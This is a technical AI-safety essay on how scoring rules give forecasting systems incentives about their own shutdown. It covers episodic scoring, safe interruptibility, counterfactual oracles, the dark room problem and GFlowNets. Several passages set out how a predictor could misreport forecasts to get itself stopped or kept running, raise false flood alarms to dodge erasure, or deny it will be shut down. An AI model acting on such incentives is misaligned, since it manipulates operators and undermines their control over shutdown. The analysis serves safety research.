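Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. A predictor trained on log scores with no added constant would have a similar incentive, and it could act on that incentive only through what it tells the operator.

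### Reward bias at the end of an episode

Real learning systems also respond to the sign of their rewards. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert while another network, the discriminator, is trained to tell the two apart. The agent gets rewards when the discriminator mistakes its behavior for the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that the usual methods implicitly give zero reward for every time step after an episode ends.

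One common reward formula in adversarial imitation learning is always positive, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. In a task it should finish quickly, it can loop near states the expert visited and never finish. Another formula is always negative, which encourages the agent to end the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies survival bias and termination bias.

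Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with a constant positive reward. They used an untrained discriminator that gave every action a 50 percent chance of being the expert's, so the reward was −ln 0.5, or 0.693, at every step, whatever the robot did. With no demonstrations and only how long it lasted to learn from, the robot still reached about a third of the expert's score. The bias toward lasting longer happened to help because the task itself rewarded survival. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, an always-positive reward made it fail completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

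They also learn a reward for the end state, so that the agent gets credit for stopping if the expert would have stopped. The 2020 paper argues that rewards that can be positive or negative overcome both biases. But Kostrikov and colleagues had found that agents with such a reward often ended episodes early at the start of training. An untrained agent is easy to tell from the expert, so most of its rewards are negative.

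A constant between the extremes would have the same problem with a predictor. Suppose c is 0.5 and every question has a true probability of 0.9. An untrained predictor that always answers 50 percent loses 0.193 points per question, so stopping it raises its total score. After training, it gains an expected 0.175 points per question, so stopping it lowers its expected total.

### When training can see the constant

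Developers often add constants to a loss or remove them without thinking about shutdown, and in ordinary supervised learning they don't need to. If a dataset contains N questions, adding a constant c to each score adds Nc to the total. The model's parameters don't affect N, so the gradient is the same with or without c.

If the forecasts can change how many questions the developers score, the expected total is E[sum of log scores] + c × E[N], and its gradient contains an extra term:

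c × (gradient of E[N]).

Training now favours parameters that lead to more scored questions if c is positive, and to fewer if c is negative. Comparing each attempt with the average of several attempts doesn't remove this effect. If every attempt contains one question, c cancels out because it shifts each score and the average equally. But if one attempt ends after one question and another continues for three, their totals differ by an extra 2c.

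Language models trained by reinforcement learning already have some control over the length of their episodes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a response ends when the model produces an end marker, so its length depends on the model's behaviour. Some training methods give zero reward to responses that exceed a limit, while others subtract a penalty that grows with the excess. A forecaster that answers one archived question per episode can change the length of its reasoning but not the number of questions that are scored.

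### Ways of counting missed questions

The agency can use several rules to handle the two questions that go unscored when it stops the predictor. The table gives the expected result under each rule when c is zero, with the first pair of columns for the cautious agency and the second pair for the thrifty one.

| Rule | Reports 0.9, stays on | Reports 0.6, is stopped | Reports 0.9, is stopped | Reports 0.6, stays on |
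|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed questions count as zero | −1.711 | −0.551 | −0.325 | −1.938 |
| Drop interrupted episodes | −1.711 | no score | no score | −1.938 |
| Average over scored questions | −0.570 | −0.551 | −0.325 | −0.646 |
| Fixed penalty of 1.386 for being stopped | −1.711 | −1.938 | −1.711 | −1.938 |
| Score recorded forecasts later | −1.711 | −1.938 | −1.711 | −1.938 |

When interrupted episodes are dropped, a month that the agency cuts short counts neither for nor against the predictor. A misreport that gets the predictor stopped therefore goes unpenalized, because the false forecast is dropped with the rest of the month. Suppose that the two later questions are coin flips in half of all months (the hard ones) and concern events with probability 0.9 in the other half (the easy ones). An honest predictor averages −1.343 a month with the cautious agency. If it reports 0.6 at the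 start of every hard month, only the easy months remain in the record and its average rises to −0.975. Adding a constant wouldn't help, because every month that remains has three scored questions.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a similar example for an agent choosing between two actions. The first action is worth 1/3 and the second 1/2, leaving out a discount factor common to both. The agent's operators interrupt it whenever the first action leads to a particular state, and they delete those episodes. The remaining data make the first action seem worth 2/3, so the agent chooses it and gets interrupted more often. The bias persists even if the operators occasionally let such an episode continue.

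Averaging over scored questions also makes c irrelevant, since c raises every average by the same amount. The predictor then gains from being stopped if the remaining questions are harder than those it has already answered, and from staying on if they are easier. In the example, misreporting to the cautious agency raises the average by 0.019. If the two later questions had nearly certain answers, misreporting to the thrifty agency would raise the average from −0.325 to about −0.184.

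When all questions are equally hard, averaging removes the incentive. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports a similar result from attempts to train a language model to reason more briefly. One method scored each response by the average probability of its tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. The method had no effect on length, because the short and long responses contained the same kind of reasoning and so had the same average.

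A fixed penalty works in the example only because 1.386 equals the entropy of two coin flips. If both later questions concerned events with probability 0.9, the predictor's expected loss from staying on would be 0.650, but the penalty for being stopped would still be 1.386, so it would gain by misreporting to the thrifty agency to avoid being stopped. Developers of coding agents use similar fixed amounts. In *FrogNano* (2026), an agent gets 1 for an ordinary success, 0 for a failure, and 0.5 if it solves the task but runs into a limit on time or length.

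Scoring recorded forecasts later is the most reliable of these rules. The predictor gives all three forecasts before the agency reads any of them, and a separate system scores each one when its outcome is known, whether or not the predictor is still running. The total always covers the same three questions, so the operator's decision can't change it and c has no effect. The developers must also use those scores to update a saved copy of the model, even if the predictor has been switched off, because discarding them would be equivalent to dropping interrupted episodes.

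The agency can't use this rule for questions it hasn't thought of yet, or when it wants next week's forecast to take account of next week's rain. In those cases, it has to score each week separately and meet the three conditions for episodic scoring.

### Safe interruptibility

Another approach lets the operator interrupt the system during training but stops it from learning from the interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to do the outside work.

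Armstrong proposed early on that the agent get a compensatory reward that cancels the bias from an interruption. The flood agency could credit a stopped predictor with the score an honest forecaster would expect on the missed questions. For two coin flips that is −1.386, or 2c − 1.386 if a constant c is added to each question's score. Unlike a fixed penalty, this credit varies with the difficulty of the missed questions, so someone has to estimate that difficulty. If the agency relied on the predictor's own forecasts for the missed questions, the predictor could report certainty on both and get the highest credit.

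Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows a different policy, such as stopping or moving away from a cliff. They call an agent safely interruptible if, however often this happens, it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action afterwards. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions, while Sarsa isn't unless it is modified. The agent must also keep exploring, so the probability that an attempted interruption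 succeeds has to stay below 1, although it can approach 1 over time.

The theorem offers little protection for current language-model forecasters, because the reinforcement learning methods used to train them usually learn from what the model actually did, as Sarsa does. The theorem also concerns interruptions after which the agent resumes learning, whereas an operator may shut a predictor down for good. And a predictor shouldn't ignore interruptions completely. If it assumes nobody will ever stop it, its forecast will be wrong when someone asks whether it will still be running next month.

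### Interruptions in the erasure design

A counterfactual oracle shuts down with a reward of zero on almost every query, because the draw rarely erases its answer. With a constant c, its expected reward is

(chance of erasure) × (c + expected log score).

As long as the answer can't affect the draw, the chance of erasure is fixed and c doesn't change which answer is best. In that case, the best answer is also the same under both forms of the quadratic rule that Armstrong and O'Rourke give for predicting a number F with an answer o. The first form is −(F − o)², and the second adds F² to it. If a company's expected profit is 6 with a variance of 4, an honest answer scores −4 on average under the first form and 36 under the second. An oracle that could influence the draw would therefore avoid erasure under the first form and seek it under the second.

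An operator could easily create that influence. Suppose the flood agency uses a counterfactual oracle to forecast the chance of a flood. The agency erases each answer with 1 percent probability, but exempts answers above 90 percent because it considers them too urgent to hide. With c = 0, an oracle that believes there is a 50 percent chance of a flood expects a score of −0.0069 if it says so and zero if it answers 95 percent, so it does best by raising a false alarm.

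Setting c to 1 reverses the problem. An oracle that assigns a 95 percent chance to a flood gets zero if it reports that figure, because the machine never scores that answer. If it reports 90 percent instead, the answer can still be scored, and its expected score is about 0.0078. The agency can avoid both distortions only by letting the draw hide urgent warnings as often as any others.

### "Will you be shut down?"

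Suppose an operator asks a predictor how likely it is to be shut down this month. The operator will keep it running only if the forecast is below 50 percent, perhaps because a product likely to be cancelled seems a poor investment. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent would then both be accurate, and each would get a log score of zero, the highest possible.

If two coin-flip questions are still to come and missed questions count as zero, forecasting shutdown scores c in total and forecasting survival scores 3c − 1.386. The predictor therefore scores higher by forecasting survival when c is above 0.693 and by forecasting shutdown when c is below it. In the river example, misreporting lowered the score by 0.226, so honest reporting scored higher for a range of constants. Here that range disappears, because the predictor can control the operator's decision without misreporting. Armstrong and O'Rourke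 consider questions like this the worst kind to ask an oracle whose answers people read, because the oracle determines the outcome more than it describes it.

If the operator recorded the forecasts and scored them later, the predictor would no longer be rewarded for choosing one answer over the other, but both answers would still be self-fulfilling. The operator could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one for keeping the predictor and one for shutting it down, but could score only the forecast for the choice it made.

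The operator also needs to score the answer after a shutdown. Suppose the scoring system stops when the predictor does, and the predictor believes it has a chance q of being shut down regardless of its forecast. If it reports p, its expected score is

(1 − q) × (c + ln(1 − p)),

which is highest at p = 0 for any q below 1. The predictor always does best by denying that it will be shut down, because nobody scores the forecast when the denial turns out to be false.

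Martin and colleagues found a similar problem in AIXI. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, and its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it actually takes tends to zero, whatever the true risk. It can't correct the error because it never observes its own death. It may still predict that some action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. A predictor trained only on records from periods when it stayed on would also lack evidence about shutdowns. A separate scoring system that keeps working after a shutdown would supply the missing cases.

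## The dark room problem

Under the log rule, a predictor loses more points the less likely it thought the outcome was. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that animals, including people, work similarly. According to their theory, predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and works to reduce its errors. Critics object that an animal with no other aim should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Explanations of why animals don't do this help show whether an AI trained to reduce prediction error would.

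### Surprise and free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston put the theory in its most general form, the free-energy principle, which covers all living things. The principle defines the surprise of a sensation as −ln p, where p is the probability that the animal's model of the world gave that sensation. This is the log score with the sign reversed. A sensation that the model treated as certain has zero surprise, and one with a 10 percent chance has a surprise of 2.303.

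An animal usually can't calculate its surprise exactly, because it would have to add up every possible cause of the sensation. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never lower than surprise. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, splits it into two parts:

free energy = surprise + KL(current belief ‖ correct belief).

The correct belief is the one Bayes's rule gives from the animal's model and the new sensation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ r), measures how far apart two probability distributions q and r are. It is the average of ln(q/r) over all possibilities, weighted by their probabilities under q. It is zero if the distributions match and positive otherwise.

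Suppose a mouse thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a cat is nearby. It expects to hear a rustle with probability 0.9 if there is a cat and 0.1 if there isn't, so a rustle has a total probability of 0.18 and a surprise of 1.715. Once the mouse hears one, the correct chance of a cat is 50 percent. If it still believes 10 percent, its free energy is 2.083. Updating to 50 percent lowers this to 1.715, the minimum for any belief about the cat. But the mouse can also move to a place where it hears only what it expects. Over longer periods, learning and evolution can change the model itself.

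### The objection and Friston's answer

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton argues that if surprise depends only on how often different sensations occur, an animal should block out its senses or move to the least stimulating place it can find. If surprise instead depends on how the animal interprets the world, he argues, almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some interpretation, which makes the theory true by definition.

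Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model. A dark room has a low H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone, but animals minimize H(s|m), their average surprise given their model m. Given their models, most animals expect food, light and company, so they would find a dark room surprising and leave. Some cave animals expect darkness and stay in it. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) likewise calls the problem a misapprehension about what "surprise" means.

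Thornton illustrates his worry with four camera robots at a football match. All four see a pink blob and act to reduce surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently. One crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob more sharply, another does nothing, and a third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognizes the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that natural selection, or the robots' designer, would keep the model with the lowest average free energy in its environment. Clark still doubts that the free-energy principle alone can determine which job the robots should do, or over what period to compare them.

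### Optimism and curiosity

Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the debate in *The Dark Room Problem*, arguing that Friston's answer puts the whole theory at risk. Hunger doesn't explain why anyone would leave the room, because a person lying in the dark can accurately predict getting hungrier and then dying. Friston's answer requires that person to predict that they won't stay in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone suspect that this is either false, because people make no such prediction, or trivial, because a theorist can "explain" any action by saying that the person predicted it. They compare it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's idea that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as no explanation.

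They also ask why a prediction should lead to action. If a thirsty person predicts that she is drinking, she can remove the error by finding water or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it is often easier.

Two groups replied in the same journal. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that animals make optimistic predictions with different degrees of confidence, or "precision". The body's expectation of adequate blood sugar has high innate precision, so an animal in a famine doesn't revise it and looks for food instead. In a hunger striker, a social expectation temporarily has higher precision than the bodily one. They say the theory is testable because, once a scientist has specified an organism, its environment and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from reducing long-term error.

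In their rejoinder *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip and a thermostat that meet every bodily need. People would still leave it. Optimistic predictions about seeing friends and going for walks could explain their leaving, but a prediction is optimistic only if it concerns something the person wants, so the explanation still relies on desires. Pessimistic predictions raise another problem. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash to limit her drinking, but if her predictions worked as goals, the expectation would make her drink more.

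Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, rely on curiosity instead. An animal that wants to reduce its errors over a long period needs to learn about the world, so it will accept more surprise now for less later. Sun and Firestone object that this reply doesn't specify the period, which could be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and doesn't explain why a terminally ill patient would take an exciting trip. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, but regard the free-energy principle as a framework for generating testable models.

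The dispute about desire has continued. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, sides with Sun and Firestone, arguing that the theory includes no desires, drives or reward signals. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020) argues that any account of behaviour must separate states that track what is probable from states that track what is valuable. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, try to explain desire through "first priors", predictions that take priority over others.

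Both replies to Sun and Firestone add something to plain error reduction to explain why an animal would leave the dark room. One adds expectations that resist evidence, and the other adds a value placed on information. Both replies may be right about animals, but a predictor's training loss need not include either addition.

### Risk and ambiguity

The mathematical version of these replies is active inference, which uses free energy to choose actions. An agent can't calculate the free energy of sensations it hasn't had yet, so it compares its options by their expected free energy, G. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, write this as

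G = ambiguity + risk.

Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would be, on average, even if it knew the true state of the world. Risk is the KL divergence KL(expected observations ‖ preferred observations). The preferences are a separate probability distribution that someone gives to the agent, with high probabilities for the observations it should seek.

Suppose an animal can stay in its burrow, where it certainly won't find food, or go to a meadow, where it has a 70 percent chance of finding some. Its preference distribution gives finding food a probability of 0.9 and finding none a probability of 0.1.

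| Option | Ambiguity | Risk | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the burrow | 0 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Go to the meadow | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.765 |

The ambiguity term favours the burrow, because nothing there is uncertain. The risk term favours the meadow and outweighs it, because an animal that prefers food would never get any by staying. Active inference agents choose at random with a bias toward low expected free energy (G), so this animal would go to the meadow about 82 percent of the time. If we swap the two preferences, we get a cave animal with a G of 0.105 for staying and 1.643 for going out, so it usually stays.

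To see what curiosity adds, suppose the meadow is either in fruit, with a probability of 0.7, or bare. The animal always finds food if it is in fruit and never does if it is bare. The chance of food is still 70 percent, but the animal can now learn which kind of meadow it is from one visit. Ambiguity falls to zero, which lowers the total by 0.611 to 0.154. This reduction is the information gain, the amount the animal expects to learn. Even an animal with no preference between food and no food would favour this meadow, with a total of 0.082 for going out and 0.693 for staying. In the original meadow, where finding food is pure luck, it would be indifferent between the two.

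Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics, but three of them had earlier extended free energy into the future in the way they considered most natural and obtained a quantity that discouraged exploration (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, 2020). So curiosity doesn't follow from minimizing free energy alone, and a theorist has to choose a formula that includes it.

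The designer also has to choose the agent's preferences. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have hardly studied how to do this, and that many use the task's reward as the preferred observation. Their paper compares four agents with different preferences in a simple grid world. Agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how the grid world worked. This supports Sun and Firestone's suspicion that much of such an agent's behavior comes from its preferences, which the designer can set as freely as a reward.

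Levine points out that if the agent's own prediction replaces the preference distribution, minimizing expected surprise sends the agent to the most predictable place it can find. In the example, its expected surprise is zero in the burrow and 0.611 in either version of the meadow. These are also the expected log losses of an honest predictor, which has no preference distribution and gets no credit for information. Exploring the meadow would lower the predictor's later losses only if it had to answer questions about the meadow anyway, which it wouldn't if it could spend every day in the burrow.

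### An agent trained to avoid surprise

The closest experiment gave reinforcement learning agents an objective of this kind. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL* (short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), rewarded agents for reaching familiar states. At each step, the reward is

r = ln p(s),

where s is the new state and p is a simple statistical model fitted to the states the agent has already seen in that episode. After each step, the system updates the model with the new state. The agent can therefore raise its reward by returning to familiar states or by staying somewhere until it becomes familiar. It also sees the model's current parameters, so it can plan for both.

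In the video game Tetris, for instance, the model records how often each square of the board has held a block. A square that was full 10 percent of the time contributes −0.105 to the reward if it is empty and −2.303 if it is full. Piling blocks to new heights therefore lowers the reward and clearing rows raises it, although the reward has no term for rows or points.

After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played a small version of Tetris almost perfectly, matching an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. In two scenarios based on the shooting game Doom, it learned to avoid fireballs. A simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly at all of these tasks. In Tetris they made increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and in the cliff task the robots jumped off.

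These environments are unstable, meaning they become more disordered if the agent does nothing in particular. Blocks keep falling and enemies keep shooting, so the agent can keep its surroundings predictable only through skilled action. The researchers checked this by estimating the entropy of the states that different agents visited. In Tetris, the entropy was 17.1 for an agent moving at random and 5.2 for the surprise-minimizing agent. In the Atari game Berzerk, it fell only from 180.0 to 177.1. The researchers expected their method to do poorly in most Atari games, where an agent can avoid surprise without doing much.

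Another test shows that an agent may accept surprise to avoid it later. Enemies chased the agent through a haunted house, and it could escape to a safe room through doors that moved between episodes. When rewarded only for low surprise, the agent didn't explore enough to find the room. When the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early in the episode but much less later.

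So an agent that seeks a dark room may be very active if it has to build one. The agent's behaviour was useful because a tidy Tetris board and an upright robot are predictable and also what the designers wanted. But predictable outcomes are not always useful. In the Atari game Carnival, the agent reduced the number of moving objects on the screen. A system that reduced movement in a town would make its residents' lives easier to predict, but would not necessarily benefit them.

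### How closely a predictor resembles the animal

The table compares four systems on the features that matter for the dark room problem.

| | Animal, according to the theory | Surprise-minimizing agent | Predictor trained on an archive | Predictor trained on its published forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it act on what it predicts? | Yes, by moving | Yes, by moving | No, the events are over | Only through its readers |
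| Is its model fixed or learned? | Partly innate, partly learned | Learned anew in each episode | Learned from past events | Learned, then updated on new results |
| Does it expect particular states? | Yes, such as a normal body temperature | No | No | No |
| Did it help to produce the data that score it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The dark room analogy fails for a predictor trained on an archive. Levine notes that a language model's average surprise at human writing is a KL divergence plus the entropy of the writing, which the model can't affect, so it can't reduce its surprise by moving to more predictable text.

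A predictor trained on its published forecasts is much more like the animal. It can change what it will later have to predict, and under any proper scoring rule it scores best on average when the outcome is certain. The problem arises only if the predictor chooses forecasts for their effects, which is the disputed premise in the argument for a residual objective. If it does, Friston's answer to the dark room problem doesn't help, because the predictor has no innate expectation of a lively world that would make a dull one surprising. If its forecasts made the world duller, retraining would teach it to expect a duller world.

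A score-maximizing predictor that has published a 90 percent chance of a stock-market crash would score better if the crash happened. In discussing pessimistic predictions, Sun and Firestone consider it absurd that someone who expects a crash would want to bring it about, which is right for people but not for such a predictor.

The curiosity reply offers little reassurance either, because it depends on a long horizon, and episodic scoring is designed to exclude later scores from the objective. A predictor with a longer horizon might explore, but it might do so to find better ways of making events predictable, as the agent in the haunted house looked for doors.

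The predictor is less worrying than the animal because its training loss covers only the questions that developers score, whereas an animal's surprise covers everything it senses, so its dark room has to be dark in every respect. A predictor scored only on questions about one bank has no direct incentive to make the rest of the world more predictable, though its incentive grows as the questions cover more of the world. Berseth and colleagues similarly found that an agent's behaviour depends strongly on which parts of its surroundings it can observe. If a predictor could choose its own questions, it could avoid surprise more easily by asking itself only trivial ones, without changing the world.

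*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) applies the dark room problem to AI agents in general. An agent that finds a highly rewarding state will try to stay in it. For example, a laundry robot rewarded for washing dirty clothes might dirty clean ones so that it can keep washing. The rewarding state need not be predictable. The dark room is the special case in which the agent is rewarded for accurate prediction.

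### A dark room and an off switch

An agent in a dark room still has observations, but they are easy to predict. Once an operator switches the agent off, it has no observations, so it can't be surprised and there is nothing to score.

Suppose each step in the room has a 99.9 percent chance of darkness and a 0.1 percent chance of a flash of light. An agent that knows these odds has an expected surprise of 0.0079 per step, or 7.9 over 1,000 steps. As with the flood agency's predictor, being switched off at the start is slightly better than staying on if missing steps count as zero, but much worse if each completed step earns an extra point. A preference for predictable observations therefore doesn't determine whether an agent gains by being switched off.

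The free-energy principle doesn't settle the dark room problem for a predictor, because it is about how living things stay alive. According to Friston and colleagues, organisms that avoid surprises last longer, and evolution has favoured organisms that expect the conditions they need to survive. Most animals would die if they stayed in a dark room without food. A predictor doesn't starve when the world becomes dull, and its loss doesn't require it to predict that it will still be running next week.

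Berseth and colleagues found that their agents in the Doom scenarios learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because a new episode put them back in a similar starting position. The reset gave them familiar observations, so they were not seeking an end to all observations. In Tetris, an agent could lose quickly by stacking its pieces in a single tower. This kept the entropy low, and the short game avoided further negative rewards.

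The researchers made the Doom agents invulnerable. In Tetris, they cleared the board after a loss but continued the episode, and the statistical model kept all the earlier states. The agent could no longer shorten its record by losing, and it learned to clear rows only after this change. Similarly, the flood agency's predictor can't shorten its record when a separate system scores all its forecasts after a shutdown.

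## Sampling explanations in proportion to a reward

To forecast a bank run, a predictor that follows Bayes's rule has to consider every explanation of past runs, weight each by how well it fits the records, and average their predictions. This sum is too large to calculate. One solution is to train a neural network to propose each explanation with a probability proportional to its weight. Researchers call the weight a reward, and the training is closely related to reinforcement learning, so it might bring back an incentive to influence events.

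### Why a Bayesian predictor has to approximate

Suppose a bank suffered a run last year for one of three reasons. Bayes's rule weights each explanation by its prior (its probability before anyone looks at the records) times its likelihood (the probability of those records if the explanation is true).

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Weight | Posterior probability | Chance of another run if true |
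|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden loan losses | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 60 percent | 50 percent |
| False rumour | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 30 percent | 10 percent |
| Faulty payment system | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 10 percent | 20 percent |

The weights sum to 0.10, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior probabilities. Averaging the last column, weighted by those probabilities, gives a 35 percent chance of another run.

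The total is easy to find for three explanations. But a realistic explanation combines many statements, and just 40 yes-or-no statements allow more than a trillion combinations. A computer may be able to quickly calculate the weight of any one combination but be unable to add up all the weights. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which set out the original plan for the Scientist AI, puts no limit on the length of a theory. Its prior halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down, so long theories count for little, but there are far too many to list.

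Older methods search for good explanations by making small random changes to a current one. They must search again for every new question, and they can stay near one group of good explanations for a long time without finding the others. Amortized inference moves most of that work into training. Developers train a network once to produce samples without a new search, so it can answer each new question quickly.

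*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a story that begins with a hungry cat and ends with a sleepy cat that is no longer hungry. A language model can easily score a proposed middle sentence, such as one in which the cat eats a mouse, by calculating the probability of the whole story. Writing a middle that suits the ending is harder, because the model produces text from left to right. Hu and colleagues therefore train a second copy of the model to write each possible middle with a probability proportional to its score.

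### Generative flow networks

Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, in 2021, with molecule design as their main example. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. The name comes from a picture of water flowing from an empty object through partly built ones to finished ones. As much water flows out of each partly built object as flows in, and the amount that reaches a finished object equals its reward.

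The most common way to train one is to minimize the trajectory-balance loss:

L(τ) = [ln Z + ln P_F(τ) − ln R(x) − ln P_B(τ)]²

- τ (a trajectory) is a sequence of steps from the empty object to a finished one.
- x is the finished object, here an explanation.
- R(x) is its reward, which must be positive.
- P_F(τ) is the probability that the network takes these steps, found by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps.
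- P_B(τ) is the probability of the same steps in reverse, if we start from x and remove one piece at a time.
- Z is a number that the network learns, its estimate of the total reward of all finished objects.

If the loss is zero for every trajectory, then Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ). The reverse probabilities sum to 1 over all the ways of building x, so summing both sides shows that Z times the probability of producing x equals R(x). The network therefore produces x with probability R(x)/Z, and Z must be the total reward over all objects. Training achieves this by scoring one object at a time, without calculating the total.

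Multiplying the three weights by 100 gives 6, 3 and 1. An untrained network might choose each explanation a third of the time. If Z is already 10 and there is only one way to build each explanation, the network's losses are 0.345, 0.011 and 1.450. The largest loss is for the faulty payment system, which the network proposes more than three times as often as it should. All three losses reach zero when it proposes the explanations 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. A system trained to maximize the weight would propose hidden loan losses every time.

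*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) notes that only one sampling policy has zero loss if the reverse probabilities stay fixed during training. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced the loss and found that it trained networks faster and better than two earlier losses, though the updates can be noisier because the loss relies on long trajectories.

Hu and colleagues compared sampling in proportion to a reward with maximizing it by asking a language model with 6 billion parameters for random whole numbers up to 100. The original model strongly favoured some numbers. Reinforcement learning taught it to give valid numbers but left it strongly biased, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's outputs and an even distribution from 3.37 to 0.0000975. When the task was to classify sentences as subjective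 or objective from only 10 labelled examples, using GFlowNet training to sample lines of reasoning beat ordinary supervised training by 10.9 percentage points. In arithmetic, with 50 demonstrations, it outperformed both supervised training and reward-maximizing reinforcement learning by 63 percent.

These problems are small compared with explaining the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that researchers had so far used such methods only in narrow domains, for theories short enough that a network much smaller than a frontier model could write them.

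### The equivalence with reinforcement learning

Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning rewards a system for variety as well as for good results. The system maximizes its expected reward plus a coefficient λ times the entropy of its choices. In the bank example, let the reward be the natural logarithm of the weight and set λ to 1:

| Policy | Average log weight | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
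| Always propose loan losses | 1.792 | 0 | 1.792 |
| Propose each a third of the time | 0.963 | 1.099 | 2.062 |
| Propose them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time | 1.405 | 0.898 | 2.303 |

Proportional sampling gets the highest total, ln 10, which is the logarithm of the summed weights. Any other policy's total is lower by that policy's KL divergence from the 60, 30 and 10 percent distribution.

Researchers initially thought that this equivalence held only when each object could be built in just one way. Suppose the false-rumour explanation consists of two statements, one about a journalist's mistake and one about how the story spread, and the network can add them in either order. Entropy-regularized learning counts each order as a separate success, so it proposes the explanations in the ratio 6 to 6 to 1, and the rumour's share rises from 30 to 46 percent.

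Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, show how to remove this bias. They add the logarithm of the reverse probability to the reward at each step. If each of two orders has a reverse probability of one half, the correction halves its weight, so together they count once. They prove that with this correction and λ = 1, the best reinforcement learning policy is the GFlowNet's policy. They also show that when a GFlowNet trains on its own samples, the trajectory-balance loss gives, up to a constant factor, the same average update as a standard reinforcement learning method.

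*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri et al., 2024) extended the correction to other values of λ and matched several more GFlowNet losses with existing reinforcement learning algorithms. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) linked GFlowNets even to reinforcement learning without an entropy term.

The equivalence also holds in practice. Tiapkin and colleagues took an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, corrected its rewards, and used it to design molecules in a space of about 10^16 states. Its samples matched the target better than those of a GFlowNet trained with trajectory balance, and it found more distinct high-scoring molecules than any GFlowNet method they tried. Earlier experiments had found reinforcement learning badly biased on this task, but they left out the correction and used other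 values of λ.

A GFlowNet maximizes the reward plus entropy by sampling in proportion to the reward. We therefore can't dismiss the worry about reward by saying that a GFlowNet samples instead of maximizing.

### A reward that no action can raise

The better defence is that the network cannot change the data that determine its reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the reward for a theory is its prior times its likelihood on a fixed dataset. A reinforcement learning agent can raise its reward by changing the world, but the Scientist AI can lower its training loss only by changing its own parameters. In the bank example, loan losses have a weight of 6 because of last year's records. The network's proposals cannot alter those records, so frightening this year's depositors would not raise its reward. A forecaster trained on settled questions likewise cannot improve its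 score by influencing events.

The paper gives further reasons why its system differs from a reinforcement learning agent trained in a simulation. The system keeps many hypotheses instead of committing to one, has no memory between queries, and answers all kinds of questions, not only those about how to reach a goal. These features may make long-term plans less likely, but they wouldn't remove an incentive to influence events if the reward depended on them. The system avoids that incentive mainly because its reward is based on fixed data.

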